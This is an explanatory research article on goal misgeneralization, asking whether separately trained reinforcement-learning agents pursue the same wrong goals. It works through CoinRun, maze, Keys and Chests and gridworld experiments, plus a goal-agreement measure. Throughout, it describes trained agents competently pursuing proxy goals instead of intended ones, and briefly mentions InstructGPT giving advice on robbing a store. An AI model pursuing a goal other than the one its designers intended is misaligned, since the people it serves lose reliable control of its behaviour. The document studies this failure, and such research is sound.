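# Whether independently trained AI agents learn the same wrong goals

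## What it means for two agents to learn the same wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which an AI agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its designers trained it for. Researchers have produced it in the laboratory many times. Whether separately trained agents go wrong in the *same* way matters because some people hope that several AI systems would keep one another in check. *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), for example, argues that a varied population of imperfect AIs could neutralise unfriendly ones through competition. That hope depends on the systems being different, because if they all pursue the same wrong goal, they may have no reason to stop each other. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) similarly argues that combining safety techniques adds no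 protection if they all fail under the same conditions.

### Reward, policy and seed

Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. An agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. A game-playing agent might get 10 points for touching a coin and nothing for anything else. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions or, strictly, into probabilities of actions. In current systems, a neural network computes the policy, and its output depends on its weights, the strengths of the connections inside it. The training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

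In this procedure, the designers choose a reward rather than writing a goal into the network. The reward shapes the weights, which produce behaviour that looks like the pursuit of a goal. That apparent goal is usually whatever the reward measured, but it can be something else.

Training also involves chance. The weights start at random values, and the examples arrive in shuffled order. A computer generates the starting weights and the order from one number, the random seed. The rest of the setup (the data, the tasks and their order, the network architecture and the algorithm) is the training recipe. Two runs of the same recipe with different seeds produce networks with different weights but often similar scores.

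Language models are trained in two main stages. In pretraining, developers expose a model to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months to produce a base model (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). They then fine-tune the base model on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks, sometimes by reinforcement learning. Two fine-tuned models can share a base model, in which case only their fine-tuning was separate.

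### Competent, and after the wrong thing

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a simulated 3D world full of obstacles that earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. The order changes between episodes, but in training an expert bot visited the spheres correctly, so the agent learned to follow the bot. When the experimenters then flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they instead replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent avoided the obstacles and kept following the bot, even though it could observe the repeated penalties it received.

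The agent with the flipped view had lost its skill, which researchers call a capability failure. The agent that followed the anti-expert had kept its skill but used it to pursue the wrong goal, which is goal misgeneralization. This second mistake is also worse, because an agent that stands still usually scores about zero in this world, while the one that followed the anti-expert got a large negative score.

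The agent only ever got points for the correct order, so the reward was not badly specified. A badly specified reward is a separate problem, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines as a mismatch between the objective developers give an AI and what they intended. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the two by the agent's score. An agent with a badly specified reward does something unintended and scores well on that reward, while an agent whose goal has misgeneralized scores poorly on its reward.

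A well-known agent, trained to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video-game level, ran to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin when researchers moved it. Reaching the coin was the *intended goal*, and running right was a *proxy goal*, meaning one that earns equal or nearly equal reward in training but calls for different actions in some other situations. Moving the coin is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets later, which are called "out of distribution". A *distinguishing test* is any situation in which the two goals call for different actions, so that the agent's behaviour shows which goal it learned.

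### The formal definition

"Competent" and "goal" are loose words. Langosco and colleagues tighten them by setting two explanations of the same behaviour against each other, an idea they take from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. On one explanation the system is an *agent*, trying to maximise some reward $R$. On the other it is a *device*, a rule $d$ that maps inputs to outputs with no aim behind it. Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, meaning the sequence of states and actions in one episode. There are many possible rewards and many possible rules, so the definition averages over each:

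$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p_{\rm agt}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R) \qquad\qquad p_{\rm dev}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p_{\rm dev}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\rm dev}(d)$$

Here $\eta_{\rm agt}(R)$ is the weight an observer puts on reward $R$ before seeing any behaviour, and $p_{\rm agt}(\tau\mid R)$ is the probability that something pursuing $R$ would produce the trajectory $\tau$. A common choice makes that probability proportional to $\exp(R(\tau))$, so that trajectories with more reward are more likely. The device terms are defined the same way, with rules in place of rewards. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if, in the test environment, its reward is low and $p_{\rm agt}(\tau) > p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$ on average over the trajectories it produces. This means that the policy fails at the intended task, and that pursuit of *some* reward explains its behaviour better than an undirected rule would.

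The experimenters checked this on a small grid, where the calculation is feasible. They found a 0.9999 probability that a policy that kept walking to the goal's old square was an agent. For a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random once off it, the probability was 0.07. The calculation becomes intractable on anything much larger, and Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior over goals is hard to write down. For their own video games, they instead propose a plausible proxy goal and check that the behaviour fits it.

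Shah and colleagues use a broader definition that does not assume reinforcement learning. It also requires that the system be *able* to do the intended task in the test setting, which roughly means that a little extra tuning would get it to do so. If the system isn't able, they count the result as a capability failure. They state that their definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally or to "desire" anything. The same is true of the agent-and-device definition, so both are definitions of behaviour.

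### Why training can leave the goal open

Suppose a household robot earns reward for fetching a mug. By accident, every training kitchen has one mug, which is the only green object and the only object on the top shelf. The robot would get the same reward for pursuing "fetch the mug", "fetch the green thing" or "fetch whatever is on the top shelf", so more training in those kitchens will not distinguish between these goals.

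*Underspecification* means that several rules or goals fit the training data equally well, so the data do not determine which one the system learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call any machine learning pipeline underspecified if it could return many different predictors that perform equally well on new data from the training distribution.

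The two goals need not tie on every training level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one. It then assumes that a small share $\alpha$ of the training levels are distinguishing, and that training stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average return (with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1). If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, some policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere still counts as good enough. So a few training kitchens with a white mug on the bottom shelf might not change which goal an agent learns.

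What each robot ends up fetching depends partly on *inductive bias*, the tendency of an architecture and training method to settle on some of the rules that fit the training data rather than others. A network that reads camera pixels may well learn to recognize green before it learns the shape of a mug. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy relies on simpler features or brings reward more often along the way. Chance determines the rest. Shah and colleagues say that which of two well-scoring solutions emerges depends on the model's inductive biases and on random effects such as its starting weights.

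Whether two robots learn the same goal depends on how strong the bias towards colour is compared with the effect of the random seed. If the bias is strong, almost every seed produces a robot that fetches green things, but if it is weak, the goal depends on the seed.

D'Amour and colleagues make a related distinction between shortcuts that improve performance in training and differences that training performance doesn't reveal. For example, doctors draw ink marks around skin lesions they think are cancerous, so a classifier that uses the ink gets more answers right. Such shortcuts should appear in every well-trained copy. But in systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records, D'Amour and colleagues found predictors that performed equally well in training and diverged under stress tests, including some from training pipelines that differed only in their random seed. Those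 predictors label inputs and don't pursue goals, so the result shows only that agents could diverge in the same way.

The theorems also do not establish how often two training runs produce the same goal. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that if a training environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one, a training strategy that may return *any* agent that does well in training may return one that pursues the other goal later. But real training methods have biases and do not treat all successful agents alike, and the theorem gives no probability for the bad outcome. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say their own result characterises the possibility of goal misgeneralization and does not model inductive bias. Measuring the frequency requires training agents and counting how often their goals match.

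### Degrees of independence

"Separately trained" covers a range of cases. Ordered roughly from the closest relatives to the most distant, two agents may differ in:

1. the seed alone, which changes the starting weights and normally the shuffling of the examples too;
2. the order of the data or tasks, as a deliberate choice (for instance, mazes before platform games in one run and after them in the other);
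3. the architecture of the network;
4. the data or tasks themselves;
5. the developer, which usually changes most of the above at once, along with choices nobody outside the company knows about.

Even when language models differ only in their random seed, they can be similarly accurate and still choose different answers. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) assembled ten training runs at each of five sizes of a small language model, varying the seeds that set the starting weights and the data order. Accuracy was mostly consistent from seed to seed, but individual multiple-choice answers varied more. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, two seeds of one model scored about 0.5.

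At the distant end of the ordering above, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' mistakes match more often when the models share a developer or base architecture, or are similar in size. This fits the ordering, but models from different companies can still be closely related. Developers can train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", which may belong to another company, a technique that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls distillation. Agents that are not closely related can also learn the same wrong goal. If two firms each trained a robot in kitchens with green mugs, using networks that favour colour, both robots would learn to fetch green things.

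### Goal agreement

*Goal agreement* is the probability that two separately trained agents pursue the same goal in the same distinguishing test. Say that a share $p_k$ of all runs of a recipe ends up pursuing goal $k$. Draw two runs at random. The first pursues goal $k$ with probability $p_k$, and so, independently, does the second, so both do with probability $p_k^2$. Adding up over the goals gives

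$$A=\sum_k p_k^2 .$$

If 90% of runs pursue one goal and 10% another, $A = 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82$. If the split is even, $A = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50$. With $K$ possible goals, $A$ cannot fall below $1/K$, so 0.50 is the minimum for a two-goal test. (Ecologists use the same sum to measure how far a few species dominate a habitat.) In the 90/10 case, the two draws are statistically independent, but the agents still agree 82% of the time because their shared recipe favors one goal.

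When two agents come from different recipes, the probability that they learn the same goal is $\sum_k p_k q_k$, where $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of each recipe's agents that pursue goal $k$. If one recipe splits 90/10 between two goals and the other splits 10/90, their agents agree only 18% of the time, even though agents from the same recipe usually agree. When an experimenter has only $N$ runs of one recipe, of which $n_k$ pursue goal $k$, the unbiased estimate of agreement within that recipe is the share of pairs of runs that match, $\sum_k n_k(n_k-1)/\big(N(N-1)\big)$. For ten runs that split nine to one, this estimate is 0.80.

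$A$ also counts agreement on the intended goal, which is desirable. To measure only agreement on wrong goals, we can leave the intended goal out of the sum. If $p_0$ is the share of runs that learned the intended goal, two runs share a wrong goal with probability $\sum_{k\neq 0}p_k^2$. Dividing this by $(1-p_0)^2$, the probability that both are wrong, gives the probability that two misgeneralizing agents learned the same wrong goal.

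| Share of robots that fetch... | Agreement $A$ | Both share a wrong goal | Same wrong goal, given both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| green thing 90%, mug 10% | 0.82 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| green thing 10%, mug 90% | 0.82 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| green thing 50%, mug 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| mug 50%, green thing 40%, top shelf 10% | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.68 |

The top two rows have the same $A$ but very different implications for safety. The last column can also mislead. When a test offers only one way to be wrong, all the wrong agents agree by construction, so the 1.00 is uninformative. A fair reading needs several wrong options and a baseline for chance agreement. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* handles this well for exam questions. With three wrong answers to choose from, two models that are both wrong and guessing at random would match a third of the time, so agreement counts as substantial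 only above that rate.

### The same goal in which test?

Suppose the robots in the last row of the table are in a new kitchen, with a white mug on the bottom shelf and a green bowl on the top one. The robots that want the mug fetch it, while those that want green things and those that want whatever is on the top shelf all fetch the bowl. An experimenter would record an even split, $A = 0.50$, with every wrong robot in agreement. If the green bowl is then moved to the middle shelf and a blue plate is put on the top shelf, the robots that want green things still fetch the bowl, but those that want whatever is on the top shelf fetch the plate, and $A$ drops to 0.42. Counting two goals as one can only raise $A$, since $(a+b)^2 \ge a^2+b^2$, so a coarse test tends to overstate how much the agents have in common.

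Langosco and colleagues could not at first tell which wrong goal their coin agent had learned, because "move right" and "move to the wall at the end" both explained its behaviour. They had to build a level with a wall the agent could pass through before they could favour "move right".

Two agents can also behave differently even though they have the same goal. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has perfectly learned the effects of both in the setting it knows. They construct two internal models of the disease that match everything anyone could observe in that setting but lead to opposite choices of treatment once a second drug holds the patient's blood pressure fixed. An observer who saw the two versions of the AI prescribe differently might conclude that they had different goals,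 although both maximise the same outcome and differ only in how they model the disease.

A goal that someone infers from behaviour is therefore a hypothesis. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) says that nobody can yet show conclusively that the systems in examples of goal misgeneralization learned a goal that is correlated with the intended one in training but not in deployment. It adds that a wrong goal is often hard to tell from a lapse of skill. The practical remedy is more tests. For example, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) evaluates agents from over 100 training pipelines in more than 250 unfamiliar environments each. The claim that a robot fetches green things is a prediction about how it will behave in new kitchens, so if it left a green kettle on the counter, that would count against the claim.

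## CoinRun, cheese mazes and keys: wrong goals that recurred across training runs

In 2022 Langosco and colleagues published the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning. They modified games from Procgen, an OpenAI suite in which a program generates new levels. This prevents an agent from succeeding by memorising a few routes. Each agent saw only the pixels on the screen and normally trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels. The variety made the agents good players, but it didn't determine which goal they learned, because in every game one feature relevant to the goal stayed the same throughout training.

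### The three games

CoinRun is the platform game behind the coin example above. The agent starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by touching a coin, which gives it 10 points and ends the episode. The coin was next to the wall at the right-hand end during training, but at a random reachable spot during testing, when the agent generally ran past it.

In the second game, the agent is a mouse that earns reward for reaching cheese in a maze. Procgen's original version puts the cheese anywhere in the maze. Langosco and colleagues trained the mouse with the cheese always in the top right corner. When they then varied its location, the mouse still went to the corner.

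In Keys and Chests, also a maze game, each key opens one chest and is then used up, and only opening a chest earns reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy, but the test levels reversed that ratio. The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless and the detour delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. Unlike the other two proxies, collecting keys is a means to the intended goal.

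### "Consistent", but over how many seeds?

These results bear on whether agents learn the same wrong goals only if retraining gives the same outcome. Langosco and colleagues address this in one sentence, saying that the behaviour "is consistent across multiple random seeds for training". Neither the paper nor its appendix gives the number of seeds or the results for each one. According to the appendix, a run took about 30 hours on a graphics processor, so I guess the number was small.

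The number of runs matters a good deal. If a share $d$ of all runs would learn some other goal, the chance that $n$ runs all learn the usual one is $(1-d)^n$. Setting this chance to 5%, the usual standard, gives the largest $d$ that $n$ unanimous runs cannot rule out, $d = 1-0.05^{1/n}$. That is 63% for three runs, 26% for ten and 3% for a hundred. With two possible goals, ten unanimous runs are compatible with a goal agreement as low as about 0.62, and three with one as low as 0.50.

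"Consistent" is also vague about degree. If one run ignored the coin in 95% of levels and another in 60%, a writer could fairly call both consistent with "move right".

Better evidence comes from Shah and colleagues, who retrained CoinRun agents using a different learning algorithm and a network with memory, over 10 seeds. Their agents also ran to the end and typically ignored a coin in the middle. They report average reward rather than a result for each seed, but the average was almost the same when the coin was invisible, which leaves little room for seeds that learned to seek the coin. To use invented figures, if agents that ignore the coin averaged 3 points by bumping into it and agents that seek it averaged 9, one coin-seeker among ten would raise the average to 3.6.

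Langosco and colleagues' own agents missed the coin slightly less often than an agent blind to it would have. A separate paper, *CoinRun* (2023), retrained the standard agent and also found a small excess of coin contacts, 3.63%. It suggests that the agent may have become better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck, and so touched more coins by accident. The same wrong goal, at least as this test measures it, therefore appeared in three separate efforts and under two learning algorithms, though all three efforts used training levels with the same flaw.

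### The wall that agents could walk through

"Move right" only summarises behaviour, and Langosco and colleagues found that it hid a difference inside a single agent. Their training method uses two networks on top of shared layers: an *actor*, which chooses the actions, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. The training algorithm uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor.

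The experimenters first tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels. Its estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. They then ran the agent in the levels with a permeable end wall. The critic's estimate peaked when the agent stood just left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. The agent still went through the wall all 114 times it got that far, whereas an actor that followed the critic's estimate would have stopped beside it or come back.

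The actor's proxy was "go right" and the critic's was "get to the wall". The two had trained together, on the same experience, and still came apart. Separately trained agents that all run to the end of an ordinary level might differ from one another in the same way. (The 114 cases are arrivals at the wall, not training runs, so they don't tell us how many seeds would share this pattern.)

### How much variety removes the proxy

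A small change to the training levels can change the goal an agent learns. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, agents pursued the coin far more often in the test, and more randomisation helped further. Shah and colleagues got a similar result with agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level. Those agents later found the coin wherever it was.

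The wrong goal was harder to remove in the maze. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the top right corner and gradually enlarged the region. The mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. This is somewhat surprising, as they note, because a mouse that walked to the corner square and stopped would often have missed the cheese in training. A mouse that did well in training must have done more, perhaps heading for the corner and then for any cheese nearby.

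In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) describe something similar in their own simple environment. Their agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the choice between them was often inexplicable. This is a problem for any measure of agreement that assigns each run one goal, because two agents with the same mixture might still make different choices in a given level.

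In July 2025 Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured the effect of variety more finely. They rebuilt the mazes as 13-by-13 grids, where an ordinary training run takes about an hour or less. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from zero to 10%, including one in 100,000, and also tested 100% for comparison. One game had cheese in the top left corner. In another, the cheese was on a dish in ordinary levels and apart from it in distinguishing ones, and touching either ended the episode. The third, Keys and Chests, had 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing ones.

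With ordinary training, agents kept the proxy in the corner game and in Keys and Chests until about 10% of levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In the dish game, 1% was enough to make them drop it, so the 2% figure from CoinRun doesn't carry over to other games. Low scores alone could have meant that the agents had lost their skill, so the experimenters also measured how well they pursued the proxy. The agents still reached the corner or the dish and picked up surplus keys.

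The experiments used 8 seeds for the corner game, 3 for the dish and 5 for the keys. The graphs show the mean and a band of one standard error, not the separate runs. The width of the band partly reflects how much the runs agreed. If half of eight agents always got the cheese and half never did, the mean would be 0.5 and the standard error about 0.19. If all eight got it in half of the levels, the mean would be the same but the standard error would be close to zero. With only three seeds, though, the band is a poor guide to how often another run would differ.

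For the first of the eight corner seeds, the experimenters also tried 122 cheese positions in one maze. Some of the agents reached the cheese in certain positions but not in others, so whether an agent "kept the proxy" could depend on where the cheese was.

The dish game shows most clearly where agreement between agents can come from. The cheese and the dish are interchangeable in its rules, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues biased agents towards the dish by encoding its position in six layers of their input and the cheese's in one. When the dish also had one layer, agents were fairly resistant to learning the wrong goal of reaching the dish, even when few training levels distinguished it from reaching the cheese. The extra layers made ordinary training much more likely to produce that goal. Any two agents with the six-layer input share a bias towards the dish before training begins, whatever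 their random seeds.

### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

The main purpose of Abdel Sadek and colleagues was to get rid of the proxy. Because ordinary training tolerates failure in rare levels, they instead minimise the worst *regret*, where regret is the gap between the best achievable return in a level and the agent's own. For a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$, with expected return $V$,

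$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta),$$

and training looks for the policy whose largest $G$ over all levels is as small as possible. A mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and a lot when it is elsewhere. A procedure that seeks out high-regret levels will therefore keep presenting it with cheese elsewhere.

If the policy can observe the whole level, one policy can be optimal in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and so in any mixture of those levels after training. This guarantee holds only for levels that the search covers, and it assumes that the reward is also correct in the rare levels.

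Real training only approximates this. One method stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. A more flexible method also edits stored levels to make similar ones. Both need an estimate of the best achievable return on each level. The experimenters tried calculating it exactly, which is feasible in small mazes, and also tried substituting the best return the agent had achieved on that level.

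In the corner game, every version of the method avoided the proxy when 1% of training levels distinguished it from the intended goal, while ordinary training still failed to. The level-editing method with exact regret avoided the proxy in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. With the practical estimate of regret, it did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. That estimate relied on the best past return, which was a poor guide to the best possible return because high returns rarely occurred by chance in levels with few chests. If training contained no distinguishing levels, the method could help only when its edits created some.

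Longer training was a weaker remedy. In the dish game, when one level in a thousand distinguished the proxy from the intended goal, agents under ordinary training gradually stopped pursuing the proxy after the usual 200 million steps. When such levels were rarer, even 1.5 billion steps did not match what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. Two agents trained the same way could therefore show different goals just because one stopped training sooner.

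### How hard the examples were to find

Shah and colleagues added examples beyond these games. Their evidence on repeat runs is uneven, and in one case they averaged the results across runs, which hides whether the runs learned the same wrong goal.

In Monster Gridworld, an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it without a shield. The experimenters trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters are nearly always around and shields are valuable, and tested them on episodes of 200 steps. After the monsters had gone, these agents kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. They did not ignore apples, so their behaviour fell between the intended goal and an unconditional preference for shields. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which include stretches without monsters, behaved as intended. The experimenters trained 10 seeds for each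 length and discarded the best and the worst before averaging. This is a reasonable way to steady a graph, but it would tend to discard a seed that had learned a different goal.

In Tree Gridworld, an agent earns reward for chopping trees, which regrow faster when more are standing. The agent never stops learning. As soon as it became good at chopping, it cut down nearly every tree, and it learned to leave some alone only after a long barren period. The published graph shows one run picked at random, but Shah and colleagues state that other seeds behaved the same way. The wrong goal was a stage that the runs had in common, so two agents compared at different points in training could have had different goals.

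The other cases involve no retraining. Experimenters gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten worked examples of arithmetic with two unknowns. When they then gave it a sum with no unknowns, it output a question about the value of "6". The agent that follows an anti-expert around a 3D world is a single trained system. The experimenters tested it with 100 random seeds, but these varied only the evaluation, so they do not represent 100 separately trained agents.

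Shah and colleagues say they deliberately designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples are little guide to how often it happens. A forum discussion of the paper, *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?*, gives the details. The failure occurred without such design in the anti-expert case and in InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chat model that gave advice on robbing a grocery store. But InstructGPT may not be an example of the failure, because OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first, and they may have rewarded such advice.

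A member of the team wrote from memory that Monster Gridworld took quite a bit of adjustment. At first the agents ran away from the monsters and didn't get shields, so the team made the monsters faster. The arithmetic example worked immediately, but many other ideas never became good enough to publish. In one, the team expected a model that summarised news to invent facts when given essays that contained none. It sometimes did, but overall it seemed to be behaving oddly rather than competently pursuing a wrong goal.

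This filtering probably makes wrong goals look more consistent across training runs, as well as more common. Researchers who want a clear demonstration will adjust the set-up until the wrong goal appears reliably. If half of the seeds learn one goal and half learn another, the example is less clear, and researchers are more likely to discard it.

### An attempt to guess the goal in advance

If agents reliably learn the same proxy, that proxy should be predictable. In a 2022 forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, two summer school participants, Julian and Stefan, guessed that an agent learns the simplest goal that succeeds in training, meaning the one that takes the fewest network parameters to specify.

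Their argument is geometric. In a network with three parameters, a goal that fixes one of them leaves a surface of networks that pursue it, while a goal that fixes two leaves only a line. A training process that moves through the space of possible networks until it finds a good solution is more likely to hit the surface. Real networks have millions of parameters or more, but the same reasoning would favour goals that leave most of them free. If that is right, training runs with different seeds should usually produce networks with the same goal.

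The post's examples only weakly support the guess that agents learn the simpler goal. For CoinRun, the post compares "go to the end of the level" with "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level". The first is obviously simpler, but the intended goal was just "pick up the coin", and it is much less clear that this takes more parameters. For Monster Gridworld, the post favours "collect shields and apples" over a rule that depends on whether monsters exist, but the trained agents' behaviour fell somewhere between the two. The Tree Gridworld result comes from a single training run, in which 256 copies of the environment fed one policy. The post treats those copies as evidence that the result is reproducible.

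One commenter thought that the order in which a network learns things might matter more than the simplicity of the final goal. On that view, the network ends up pursuing the proxy because it learns the proxy first, and a training method that changed the order could change the goal. The post proposed training a few hundred random instances of a network and looking at the distribution of solutions, but neither the poster nor the commenter had the time. Other researchers later did something close to this with a maze agent that had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line.

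## Maze agents that differ only in random seed

In a second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line. The line appeared at a random spot in each maze, so no corner or direction could serve as a proxy. They then tested the agent in mazes that held a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), not counting cases in which the only way to the gem ran through the red line.

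This looked like a preference for colour over shape. It was a mistake only if the designers wanted the agent to reach lines rather than yellow things. The training levels were consistent with both goals, so a retrained agent could plausibly learn either one.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, retrained the agent on a much larger scale. They trained over 1,000 agents, in batches that varied only the random seed, and tested them on more than 10 million episodes. Their experiment is the most direct test of whether chance alone can change the goal an agent learns.

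### A smaller maze

They first reran the original experiment and found a problem with it. The game draws each maze as a 512 by 512 pixel image, then shrinks it to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In the largest mazes, which are 25 squares a side, each square ends up two or three pixels across. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem only about 20% of the time. An agent that went to the gem instead of the red line therefore often had no red line in view, so the 89% is weaker evidence about colour than it seems. The gem was also a slightly different yellow from the training line, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

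Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version without these flaws. Every maze is 5 by 5 squares and has no dead ends, so the agent can always reach one object without crossing the other. The lines and gems come in pure colours and stay visible after shrinking. A training run takes about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, which made hundreds of runs practical. The first agent they trained this way preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original.

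They then trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, for 10 million steps each, and tested every agent on the same 1,000 mazes, none of which had appeared in training. The first of two measurements was skill, defined as the average number of steps an agent took to reach either object. A trained agent takes about 4 steps, and one that moves at random takes about 96. An agent that solved most mazes quickly but got stuck in the rest would look unskilled by this average, but they rarely saw this.

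The second measurement was preference, the share of mazes in which the agent reached a given object first. A skilled agent on its way to one object will sometimes step on the other by accident. To find out how often, they tested an agent in mazes with a yellow line and an invisible object, and it stepped on the invisible one about 20% of the time. An agent that pursues only the gem will therefore reach it first in about 80% of mazes, so they treated 80% as full preference. The useful scale runs from roughly 20% to 80%, and a score of 50% means no preference. (An agent that simply went to whichever object was nearer would also score about 50%.)

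### Red line, green line, blue line

With the red line and the yellow gem, most of the 100 agents kept their skill and strongly preferred the gem. Several others were just as skilled but preferred neither object. Nothing in this test suggested that the agents had learned very different things.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then replaced the red line with a green one and retested the same 100 agents. The agents mostly kept their skill, but many now preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Both groups included fully capable agents. With a blue line, the agents went for the gem again, and some lost much of their skill.

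The agents had differed from one another all along, but the red line didn't reveal it. To use invented round numbers, a batch that splits 95 to 5 in the red test has a goal agreement of about 0.90, and if the same batch splits 60 to 40 in the green test, its agreement there is about 0.52. Someone who had trained three of these agents and tried only the red line would very probably have reported that the preference for yellow was consistent across seeds. That report would have been accurate but of little use for predicting what the three agents would do in the next maze. The same doubt applies to the other results that researchers have called consistent after a single kind of test.

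### Why the colour of the line mattered

The agent receives a colour image as three grids of numbers between 0 and 255, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is 255 in the red and green grids and 0 in the blue one. Because yellow has no grid of its own, an agent that has to find a yellow line can look for a line that is bright in the red grid, the green grid or both. All three methods work equally well in training.

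On a plain black background, where every grid reads 0, the objects look like this:

| Object | Red grid | Green grid | Blue grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | line | line | nothing |
| Yellow gem | gem | gem | nothing |
| Red line | line | nothing | nothing |
| Green line | nothing | line | nothing |
| Blue line | nothing | nothing | line |

When an agent that relies only on the green grid has to choose between a green line and a yellow gem, it goes to the line, because the line in its grid looks exactly like the one from training and the gem does not. When the choice is between a red line and a yellow gem, the red line is missing from its grid, so it goes to the gem, the only object there. The first choice looks like a preference for shape and the second like a preference for colour, although the agent is doing the same thing both times. An agent that relies on the red grid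 should make the opposite choices.

The original mazes had textured backgrounds, so a green line, which has a value of 0 in the red grid, shows up there as a dark line against a bright texture instead of disappearing. The textures are also uneven across the three colours, so some objects stand out more in one grid than in another. Ramanauskas and Şimşek believe this is why the red-line test gave a more uniform result than the green-line test.

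To check, they trained 100 new agents with black backgrounds. The results for the red and green lines were now much more alike, as expected if the textures had caused the difference. They also tested which line these agents chose when given a red one and a green one, with no gem. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they had learned to use both grids.

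### How much the channels explain

If the explanation is right, agents that prefer the green line to the red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line, because both preferences would come from relying on the green grid. Ramanauskas and Şimşek ran a linear regression across the 100 agents and found that preference between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly agents preferred the gem ($R^2 = 0.56$). They call this relationship reasonably strong but less robust than they expected.

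Both tests include the red line, so an agent that avoided red lines for some unrelated reason would score high on both. The evidence for which grid an agent uses also comes from its choices, not from examining its network. Still, the black-background result was what the explanation predicted, and it is hard to see why a real preference for shape would depend so heavily on whether the line was red or green.

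Some agents don't fit the channel explanation. Agent-8894 (the number is its random seed) preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem. An agent that used only the green grid could not have these preferences, because it would not detect the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that this agent may have learned to recognise the shape of a line and also favoured green, though less strongly than lines. If so, at least one seed produced a goal closer to "reach the line" than the channel explanation allows.

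In the test with two lines, agents that preferred the red line lost some skill, while those that preferred the green line did not. This difference is unexplained, but the colours of the maze walls or of the mouse may be responsible.

The most puzzling result comes from 100 agents trained to reach a red line on a black background. A red line appears only in the red channel, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected all the agents to rely on that channel and behave alike. But when given a choice between a yellow line and a red gem, the agents split roughly evenly. The yellow line looks identical to the training line in the red channel, so an agent that used only that channel and recognised shape would have gone to the yellow line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they do not know how to explain the split.

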